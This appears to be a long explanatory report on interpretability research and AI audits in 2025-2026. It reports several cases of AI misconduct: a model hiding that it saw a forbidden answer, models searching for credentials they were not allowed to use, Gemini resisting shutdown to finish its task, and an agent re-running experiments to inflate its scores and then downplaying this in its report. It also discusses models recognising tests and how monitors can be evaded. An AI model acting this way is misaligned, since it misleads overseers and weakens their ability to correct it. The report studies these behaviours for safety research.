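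Anthropic changed the training of Mythos Preview several times in response to its reckless actions, and the final version was much improved. But people had found those actions by using and monitoring the model. Analysis of the model's internals came afterwards and helped to explain them. In one case, the model saw an answer it was not supposed to see and later hid this. No worrying features were active when it ran the search that exposed the answer, which suggests an accident, but features for cheating and avoiding suspicion became active once it had seen the answer. Reading the transcript alone would have left more doubt about when the model's actions stopped being accidental.

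The researchers also found that they could not rely on a feature's name to predict the effect of changing it. In one transcript, the model searched for login details it had no permission to use. When the researchers suppressed a feature for unsafe code, the model did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Vectors for peaceful or relaxed moods made destructive actions more likely, while vectors for frustration made them less likely, apparently because the model reasoned before acting.

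### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards and went only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both treats analysis of the model's internals as a regular part of the assessment. The automated monitoring covered whether the model was aware, without saying so, that it was misbehaving, being tested or being graded. It also covered negative reactions and the model's reasons for stopping a task early.

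Much of the new work concerned grading awareness, where the model takes into account how its answer will be scored. It became more common during training, varied between kinds of programming task and was less common in real use. When the researchers steered against it, the model communicated differently in programming tasks. Grading awareness matters even if the model never misbehaves, because a model that writes for a grader may explain its work less usefully to a person.

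Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions while its activations indicated that it recognised them as violations. It had found much the same in Mythos Preview two months earlier. Anthropic still judged the overall risk from misalignment to be low and released the model. The two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, differed mainly in Fable 5's safeguards, which block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. As with Mythos Preview, concerns about the model's capabilities affected who could use it more than the findings from its activations did.

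Models are recognising tests increasingly often. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned testing much more often than its predecessors, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. This recognition still had only modest effects on its behaviour. If a model's representations come to distinguish the two fully, good test scores will be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use, and developers will rely more on steering or on records of real work.

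### How Google DeepMind's probes differ from an audit

Google DeepMind's probes, which outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, help a company notice dangerous users. Anthropic's audits before release have to find out whether the model itself behaves badly, so the probes' success does not show that a company can carry out such an audit.

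## How fast model development outdates the tools and also supplies new ones

Between September 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic examined the internals of at least four new models before releasing them. Probes, steering vectors and features are specific to one model's weights, so researchers generally have to rebuild or at least recheck them for each new model. A method that takes two years to develop has to work on models that did not exist when the research began.

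### How fast capability grows

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of the pace. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a study lasting *t* months it therefore grows by a factor of

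$$2^{t/3.6}.$$

At the current pace, the time horizon grows about 10-fold during a one-year study and about 100-fold during a two-year study. For 2019 to 2025, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about 7 months, which amounts to only an elevenfold increase over two years. A one-year study now spans about as much growth as a two-year study did then. Sparse autoencoders took 17 months to get from their first detailed results to DeepMind's practical tests, and at the current pace the horizon would grow 26-fold in that time.

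The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth over a year between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The time horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

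A tenfold increase in time horizon is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

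Even a perfectly measured time horizon would show how capable a model is, not how hard it is to interpret. METR measures how long tasks take people and whether the model completes them, which doesn't require looking inside the model. A developer can train an existing model to complete longer tasks without adding layers, and a probe for the improved model would be no harder to build. Anthropic used steering vectors to suppress test recognition in Sonnet 4.5, and the method still worked about six months later in Mythos Preview, although the horizon roughly triples in that time at METR's pace. Conversely, a model that stops writing out its reasoning becomes harder to follow even if it completes the same tasks.

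### Why long reasoning and agents are harder to explain

Many mechanistic methods explain a single prediction, that is, why the model favours a particular word fragment as the next one in a text. They work well for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, because the model answers it in one step. Orgad and colleagues point out that many studies still examine only single predictions, although in real use a model writes many fragments in a row. A reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. An agent also runs programs, searches for information, reads the results and acts on them, over many turns.

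*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a 2026 study of whether written reasoning affects a model's answers, calls circuit tracing "labor-intensive and limited to individual examples". If tracing one fragment took two hours, tracing a chain of reasoning with 5,000 fragments would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

Random sampling also limits what a circuit can explain. The model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability, and the software then usually draws one at random. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing "wait" at some point and rechecking its sum. If it does, it reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and otherwise only 40% of the time. A circuit can explain why the chance of "wait" is 5%, but not the difference of 50 percentage points in accuracy, which arises over hundreds of later steps. To measure that difference, a researcher has to let the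 model continue many times from the same point, with and without the word.

Some causes of an agent's behavior lie outside the model. If the agent runs a program, the model's activations can show how it wrote the code and read the result, but the calculation took place elsewhere. A decision may also depend on a file the agent read fifty turns earlier, so the researcher first has to find out which earlier text matters. Google DeepMind lists sampling, many turns and tool calls among the reasons a nearly complete account of a model still seems far off.

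Reading a model's written reasoning does not reliably avoid these problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites 2024 work that found models follow the written steps and take shortcuts to the answer at the same time, and that the two paths merge only in later layers.

Researchers have extended their methods mainly by asking narrower questions or accepting less detail. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) focuses on the first fragment of a reply and identifies a direction in the activations that governs the decision to call a tool and carries over to other settings. This reduces part of an agent's behaviour to a single prediction, which older methods can handle, but leaves out how the agent arrived at its plan. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives up circuit-level detail to cover many more examples. Earlier researchers had steered models along truth directions to get more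 truthful answers, but in this paper such steering failed to switch models from one type of behaviour to another.

Probes adapt more easily, because a probe can read every step of a long text with very little computation. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) cites probes that use a model's activations to predict whether an intermediate step is correct. Researchers can also reduce the work by studying only what reasoning training changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this for a pair of models with 7.6 billion parameters, using about 8,000 features per layer, compared with 32,000 in an older method of comparing similar models.

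A bigger change would be for models to reason in their activations instead of in words. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined small models trained to do so. In a version of GPT-2, the researchers recovered a chain of reasoning for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. With Llama 3.2 1B, a model about ten times as large, the share fell by up to 49 percentage points. The researchers do not claim that either model used the reasoning they recovered. They also think some standard methods may fail on models trained from the start to reason this way.

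### What it costs to find features in a larger model

Tracing circuits needs features that connect one layer with the next, and the usual tool for this is the **cross-layer transcoder**. Each layer of a language model has one part that moves information between positions in the text and another, made of neurons, that processes each position. A cross-layer transcoder replaces the neurons. It reads features at every layer, and each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of all later ones:

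$$\hat y_m = \sum_{\ell\le m}\sum_j f_{\ell j}\,d_{\ell j\to m},$$

where *ŷ* is the rebuilt output of layer *m*, *f* is the strength of feature *j* at layer *ℓ*, and *d* is the direction that this feature adds at layer *m*.

Every feature therefore needs a separate direction for each layer it can affect. With *L* layers, *N* features per layer and *n* numbers in each activation, the number of parameters is approximately

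$$P = N n\left(L+\frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right).$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of layers, so the transcoder grows faster than the model it is supposed to explain.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these networks, reports that training a transcoder on eight H100 chips took 5 hours 4 minutes for GPT-2 and 17 hours 35 minutes for Llama 3.2 1B, or about 41 and 141 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). Both transcoders had 32 features for every number in an activation. The estimates below assume the same ratio and the same amount of training text for larger models, and that GPU-hours are proportional to *P*.

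| Model | Layers | Numbers per activation | Transcoder parameters | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 20 billion | 141, measured |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 390 billion | About 2,700, estimated |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 7 trillion | About 49,000, estimated |

The estimates could be several times too high or too low. Between GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the transcoder grew twelvefold but its cost rose only 3.5-fold, partly because the GPT-2 run used slower, more precise arithmetic. A larger transcoder probably needs more training text, which would raise the cost, but a researcher can lower it by settling for fewer features.

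A few thousand GPU-hours cost thousands of dollars, which is little for a large AI company but a lot for many university groups. The final training run may also cost less than the experiments before it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports the computing time for simpler transcoders that each handle one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Training five sets for all the model's layers took about 140 GPU-hours, or 28 per set, while training runs and trials of different settings on a single layer took about 300. The paper also finds that many of the features are "neurons in disguise", so researchers might save some of this money by starting with the neurons.

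Sharing trained tools also saves money. The transcoders in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* took about 800 GPU-hours, including debugging, but anyone who downloads them can repeat the other main experiments on one workstation chip. Sharing doesn't help outsiders study a model whose weights are secret.

Even an expensive transcoder only roughly copies the model. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced all the neurons of an 18-layer model with a transcoder, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. If each step of a longer text independently had a 50% chance of matching, ten steps in a row would match about once in a thousand attempts. To compensate, they add corrections so that the copy matches the model exactly on the prompt they are studying, but the corrections are unexplained. Researchers also keep the original model's attention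 patterns, which determine which earlier text it draws on, and in a long chain of reasoning those patterns may be much of what needs explaining.

### What stronger models supply

Some research has to wait for a more capable model. Google DeepMind observes that recent models show signs, absent in earlier ones, of scheming, recognising tests and exploiting flaws in how they are graded. Researchers could not have tested a method for suppressing test recognition on models that did not recognise tests. When today's models are poor stand-ins for future ones, the team usually recommends postponing the study until better stand-ins exist.

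Stronger models may also make better tools. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are language models, so they might improve as language models do, though this is not yet clear.

The most obvious gain from newer models is that they save researchers labour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used Claude to make between 50,000 and 80,000 judgements about features, which would have taken a person 830 to 1,330 hours at a minute each. AI also wrote almost all the code for ErnestScribbler's check of the METR trend. Google DeepMind says that some interpretability investigations are now systematic enough for agents to carry out.

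The same AI labour also makes models improve faster. METR studied this at Anthropic and found, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the finding is right, interpretability will lose ground unless it gains at least as much from AI labour as the rest of AI research does.

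### How well agents do open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the original authors graded the results. Both questions are close to interpretability. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the kind of data given to a model for tables has changed, and the agent looked for signals inside the model.

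Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. The authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent dropped all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Human interpretability researchers make the opposite mistake when they announce a success before trying a simple baseline. The agents were better at checking their successes. After a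 harsh automated review, the persona agent compared its method with a rival form of steering on an equal training budget and withdrew its main claim because it no longer held.

The study is small, and some of its leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's strongest model. But a run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways.

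In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI with a numerical target. Each AI agent had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one it had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report.

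Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps because their agents had no single score to raise. But an interpretability agent told to raise the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders might do so within weeks without making the features any more useful.

The field most needs better tests, and agents are weak at designing them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

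*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) gives some reason to expect more from agents soon. An agent chose its own question and wrote a paper in each of five runs, and AI reviewers rated all five papers at or near workshop standard. But no human expert graded these papers, and in Kirgis and colleagues' study, one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of work that the experts later rejected. A better reason is progress, which Owen and Bye consider exceptionally fast. They say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

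### When the tools can keep up

Suppose a project needs *J* months of judgement, such as choosing the question and deciding whether to believe the results, and *E* months of engineering. If agents do the engineering *s* times as fast, it takes

$$T = J+\frac{E}{s}.$$

If a one-year project consists of four months of judgement and eight of engineering, and AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 4.8 months. At METR's current pace, the time horizon then grows 2.5-fold during the project instead of tenfold. If AI also halved the doubling time, to 1.8 months, the time horizon would grow about sixfold. Even if the engineering took no time, the four months of judgement would remain, so further gains would have to come from agents that choose and judge research better.

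That growth affects some tools more than others. Probes and steering vectors take little compute to rebuild, so they can keep pace as long as researchers can read the new model's activations and the concept still corresponds to a direction in them. Cross-layer transcoders will fall behind on the largest models unless they become much cheaper or companies spend far more on them. Circuit tracing will fall behind on long reasoning unless agents can do most of the tracing and people can check a sample of it. All of these methods would be at risk of failing if models began to reason in a form that researchers could not read with existing tools.

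Tools are most likely to catch up with new models on tasks where an agent's answer is easy to check, such as finding a planted flaw or predicting how a model will behave after a particular change to its activations. Agents can attempt these tasks thousands of times, and a wrong explanation will usually fail the check. For a flaw that nobody planted, someone still has to decide whether the explanation is true.

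Researchers can also study a model that will not change. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B will be the same in two years, so a slow, careful study of them could still help anyone using that model then. A company that has to decide about a new model next month can use the study only if its methods also work on the new model.

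## Google DeepMind's change of course and the defence of basic research

Interpretability researchers must divide their time between slow studies of old models and quick answers about new ones, and in December 2025 they argued openly about which to prefer. On 1 December, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that over the past year it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, which would mean working out every step of what a trained model does. The team now picks problems it thinks matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and uses whatever method solves them. Within eight days, two other researchers had published defences of more basic work.

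### Why the team stopped trying to understand everything

The team was disappointed by how little progress anyone, itself included, had made towards complete understanding. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with substantial error, and larger ones keep revealing new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, so the error contains some of what the model has learned. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

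Another obstacle is self-repair. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts often make up for some of the loss. If a part normally adds 10 points to the right answer's score, and other parts supply 7 of those points once it is switched off, the researchers measure a loss of 3 and underestimate what the part does.

Google DeepMind's team does not rule out reaching complete understanding with more time and money, and it wants some people to keep trying. The team asks whether it is just giving up, answers "Maybe?", and says its real goal was always to make AGI go well.

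The team wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years, by about the end of 2035. It especially values work that does so within two to five years, between December 2027 and December 2030, because it thinks AGI could plausibly arrive that soon and that the scenarios where it does are the most important to influence. It would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that people can check.

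### Proxy tasks, simple tools and a two-week limit

A project in the new style starts from a goal that is a step towards safe AGI, such as finding hidden aims in future models. Nobody can study future models yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task on a present one, such as finding an aim that colleagues have planted. A proxy task is good if success at it would make them believe they were closer to the real goal. On a badly chosen task, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss a model that lies without writing out its plan.

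The researchers then try the easiest methods. They reword the prompt, read the model's written reasoning, train a probe or add a steering vector. They may also write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. They turn to more elaborate methods only when these fail. Like Nanda, the team no longer thinks looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its outputs.

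Researchers can also start from curiosity, but for a limited time. The team aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working. By then, the researchers should have a prediction that people can check without using interpretability's own concepts. If they don't, they can set one more limited period before moving on. An idea therefore gets about a month, far less than the team gave sparse autoencoders.

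One project that the team supervised began with no particular use in mind but produced a measurable result. It compared a reasoning model with the simpler model it had been trained from. The two differed mainly at a few points, such as where the reasoning model began a sentence with "Wait" and went back over its work. The researchers guessed that the simpler model could also recheck its work but didn't do so at the right points. To test this, they had the simpler model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

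### A model that would not shut down

The team's study of shutdown resistance is the simplest example of the method. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown command to finish a task. Many people took this as a possible sign of a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, published earlier in 2025, investigated the behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

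The model worked through maths problems, running a command to get each new one. The third time, it learned that running the command again would shut it down before it could submit its answers. The team counted the model as complying only if it ran the command immediately. Looking around the computer first counted as a failure, so the test was stricter than Palisade's. Each figure below comes from 1,000 attempts.

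| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Between the tests in the second and third rows, the researchers read what the model had written just after the shutdown message. Whenever it failed to comply, it said it had to find a way to finish the task, or at least save its work. So they told it which instruction took priority, and the resistance disappeared. The same wording worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 attempts each.

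The team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour and that this test was poor evidence of a survival drive, though it did not claim to have ruled one out. In a third of the failures without advance warning, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so the model may not have treated the shutdown as having real consequences.

There is better evidence for the explanation than for the fix. Even if 1,000 attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could be up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Palisade also tried clarifying the instructions, but its wording did not completely stop the resistance, and it worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording in Google DeepMind's own tests. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some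 Frontier LLMs* (2026) and found large differences between models and between wordings. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing instructions.

One commenter on the study objected that the team had explained away what people worry about. A model that resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing a task could reason the same way about almost any task, the commenter argued, and nobody can write a clarifying instruction for every case. A reply agreed about what Gemini did but not about how worrying it was. It distinguished this narrow reasoning about one task from a general habit of self-preservation learned in training, for which the test gave no further evidence.

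The study did not examine Gemini's internals, because white-box methods would have been expensive on such a large model and it was enough to read the model's written reasoning and reword its prompts. It is therefore good evidence that interpretability researchers can produce useful answers quickly, but no evidence that studying a model's internals produces them. The team accepts this, since its work now includes explaining behaviour without using internals, and using internals for purposes other than explanation. The study's approach also depends on models writing down why they act, which some newer models do less reliably.

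### Galileo's telescope

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, answered the team in a workshop talk that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field with the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who by 1600 had turned a decorative craft into a very useful trade in spectacles. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker put lenses in a tube and applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it in June 1609, built his own and raised the magnification from 3 times to 20. He showed Venice's senators ships up to fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary.

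Then Galileo pointed the telescope at the sky. He saw moons circling Jupiter, which supported Copernicus's claim that the Earth is one planet among several. People working only on better spectacles or earlier warning of ships would have had no reason to look there. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance, because for the first time people can study a second example of thinking and take it apart. They could use it to ask what a belief is, or what it means to think, even if the answers have no practical use.

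A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's essay argues more generally that a researcher who considers only plans that seem likely to work within ten years will tend to reject the most important ones, because those are the hardest to justify in advance. The reader gives the example of Newton and Darwin, who could not have said what their theories would be good for before they had them.

Examples like these are selective, because history remembers the curious people who found something. Galileo is also not a very good example of patience, since he was sketching the Moon within months of hearing about the telescope. Another reader pointed out that Galileo had not been idly curious either, as he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. A researcher with an important question, a new instrument and quick results would probably have satisfied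 the DeepMind team as well.

Interpretability has a better example in the research on how models store facts, which Bau lists among the scientific work he wants to defend. That research soon led to tested methods for editing single facts.

Bau thinks the most important reason for interpretability is to keep people able to understand a world full of intelligent machines. He ranks this above pure science and above catching deceptive models, which he considers the most pragmatic part of the work. One example of such understanding comes from chess, where researchers have extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play, and taught them to grandmasters. That result is practical, though it does not make AlphaZero safer.

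### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, shares the DeepMind team's concern with safety but not its conclusion. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), speaking for himself, compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each attempt gives the programmer a little information, and their overall picture may be wrong. A debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. Gao expects complete understanding to help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is pretending to be.

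His other argument is that understanding lasts longer. A program fixed by changing settings until it works may break after the next update, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail just as suddenly on a new kind of model. Someone who knows why the method works has a better chance of predicting the failure.

Gao disputes that such research lacks feedback. One strict test is to write a description of when each feature is active, predict the activations from the descriptions alone, put the predictions into the model and see whether it still works. A similar test checks whether a proposed circuit is enough on its own to produce a behaviour. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to work up to the stronger ones. This leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but it also means the field is very far from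 its goal.

Circuits have become much simpler. In 2022 researchers explained how GPT-2 Small predicts the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and the explanation left out the model's neurons. For behaviours of similar complexity, OpenAI's recent circuits need about six channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one fully in a day.

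The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier work, because OpenAI trained special models with few connections, while the earlier researchers explained an existing model. Gao admits this, and expects that researchers could extend the method to ordinary models. His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model, from which researchers might learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He gives no dates for either.

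In the comments, one critic argued that nobody can fully understand a model, because it contains more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. The critic added that looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve this, since something elsewhere in the model might make the answer wrong. The critic also saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give. These objections resemble Hendrycks and Hiscott's, but the critic still wanted most of the research to continue, partly because it may carry over better to very different AI systems.

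A supporter gave what may be the best argument for Gao's side. Using any internal signal to choose or train models favours those that hide what the signal detects. Training on a scan's results, which Amodei warned against, is one example. Every partial method therefore becomes less useful as people rely on it more. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would help developers remove the cause of a problem. The supporter thought a research programme was promising if it could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of AI labour.

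*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes a position between the two. It credits the pragmatic side with insisting on real behaviour and data, but argues that both visions are incomplete.

### The experiment that both sides can claim

The DeepMind team's first example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests, it began to misbehave. This simple method changed how people interpreted a safety score, although nobody fully understood what was happening inside the model.

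But according to the same essay, the work began without a proxy task, when someone on Jack Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave any worse, so the researchers had to keep experimenting to understand the results. Lindsey told Google DeepMind that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful during the research.

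Another project under Lindsey began with the vague question of what a chatbot's assistant character is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal, longer than the two-week limit normally allows. They then found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character, so they could test, for example, whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to jailbreak.

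The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's team can reasonably explore because its members have excellent judgement and are among the first to see inside new models, where many discoveries are easy to make. If that is right, a university group working on an older public model needs the two-week limit more than Anthropic does. The example supports Bau's view of how to find an idea and the DeepMind team's view of how to check it.

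### Why people still call the field basic research

In August 2025, ahead of a meeting called "Interpretability: the next 5 years", *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) described an awkward time for the field. Success stories were multiplying, yet researchers were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Researchers' own accounts of the field give outsiders some reason for these reactions.

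Most recent interpretability work has tried to find features, but Sharkey and colleagues report that there is no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. Sparse autoencoders describe a model's activations but not how its weights produce them. A circuit that matches the model well on average over a task can match it badly on individual prompts. Researchers have also tended to choose tasks that are easy to study, and attempts on less convenient tasks have gone worse.

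Biologists share knowledge about the fruit fly and the mouse, but interpretability researchers have not agreed on a common set of models to study, so it is hard to check one group's findings against another's. These are questions for basic research, as the OECD defines it.

Sharkey and colleagues wrote in a January 2025 paper that the field had produced few tools that people used to make leading AI systems safer. Anthropic's audits have since weakened that claim. The paper recommends pursuing scientific and engineering goals together, and its 29 authors include Neel Nanda, Lindsey and Bau. It does not necessarily represent each author's view, but it suggests that the people who took different sides that December held fairly similar views in January.

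Other obstacles come from how the field judges research. Orgad and colleagues point out that a researcher can publish a new interpretability method without showing any use for it, while reviewers may dismiss a useful application as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat the old ones on an established benchmark. Interpretability has few benchmarks that everyone accepts, so papers are published with weak comparisons or with results that hold only for small models and artificial tasks.

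Even a good method can be hard for others to adopt. It usually requires specialised software and detailed knowledge of how models work, and it nearly always requires the weights. The weights of the models that cause the most concern are often secret, so most researchers cannot try their methods on those models. Conferences could change what they reward within a year or two, but better incentives would not give academics access to secret weights, which depends on the companies that own them.

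At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who said the work was not actionable enough. The share in the whole field may be higher, because the workshop's subject probably attracted unusually practical papers. But a single dissatisfied reviewer was enough for a paper to be counted. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, each reviewer would have made the complaint about only 8% of papers.

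Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured influence more broadly in *From Insights to Actions*. They analysed 185,384 papers connected with two leading language-processing conferences and surveyed 138 people, most of whom did not work on interpretability. They defined interpretability work broadly, including studies of how models behave. Of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the field, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability or analysis paper. They conclude that such work cites interpretability research but is probably not driven by it.

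The other 22 papers, or 44%, were strongly influenced by at least one. It is hard to say whether 44% is low without the same figure for another subfield, such as translation. Mosbach and colleagues also looked at 456 outside papers that drew heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and more than a third proposed a new method. Among the respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them ideas for research.

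Most respondents thought that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than the others did. They may know the field better, or they may be judging its average paper while outsiders judge the few famous ones. Respondents thought interpretability had helped the engineering of large language models least, and 31% called it unimportant for that work. Mosbach and colleagues reached almost nobody in industry outside research, and their citation data end in 2023, so they can't show what companies have done with the field since.

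### Six kinds of research with different waiting times

By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had included the argument in a broader overview of the field. They divide interpretability research into six directions and judge how soon each is likely to have an impact.

| Direction | Aim | Expected time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve safety tasks without complete understanding | Short | High | Medium |
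| Ambitious | Explain completely how a model works | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities form during training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and prevent bad behaviour during training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Have software and AI agents do the analysis | Short | Medium | Low |

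These are judgements, and "short", "medium" and "long" are not defined in years. If the judgements are right, developers will wait much longer for tools that a deceptive model probably could not fool than for tools that it might. However, the high rating for the ambitious direction assumes that researchers achieve complete understanding, while the ratings for probes and steering describe tools already in use.

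Barez and colleagues also find that researchers across the field often assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption they call "largely untested". They want developers to use mechanistic methods as one protection among several, and they consider better evaluation and safety benchmarks the most urgent need. They also expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. That claim is stronger than their evidence supports, since they found no clear benefit from current mechanistic tools for agents that investigate models.

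Anthropic now describes its interpretability team much as DeepMind describes its own. The team's early work mapped models' internal mechanisms, and it now increasingly applies its methods to real models to understand why they behave as they do. This fits Lindsey's account of the team's new priorities. However, Anthropic was already studying Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024, so the change since then is mostly in the questions its researchers ask.

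### Facts, timelines and goals

Much of the dispute comes down to how people value an uncertain project. A simple estimate is

$$\text{value} = p\,q\,V,$$

where *p* is the chance that the project succeeds at all, *q* is the chance that a success comes in time to be used, and *V* is how much the success is worth. Suppose a project with a proxy task has a 30% chance of success, a 90% chance of being in time, and a value of 1. Its estimate is 0.27. An open-ended project has only a 2% chance of success but is worth 50 times as much, so its estimate is *q*. It is the better choice if its chance of being in time is above 27%, and the worse one if it is below.

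The disagreement about *p* is factual. Gao thinks researchers can keep making circuits simpler and more faithful until they understand a whole model, while the DeepMind team doubts it. An interpretable GPT-1 would support Gao's view, and several more years of near-zero scores on strict tests would count against it. The two sides could also settle part of this with a shared test, such as a blind search for planted flaws, since Google DeepMind says it would welcome any complicated method that clearly beats simple ones on an important task.

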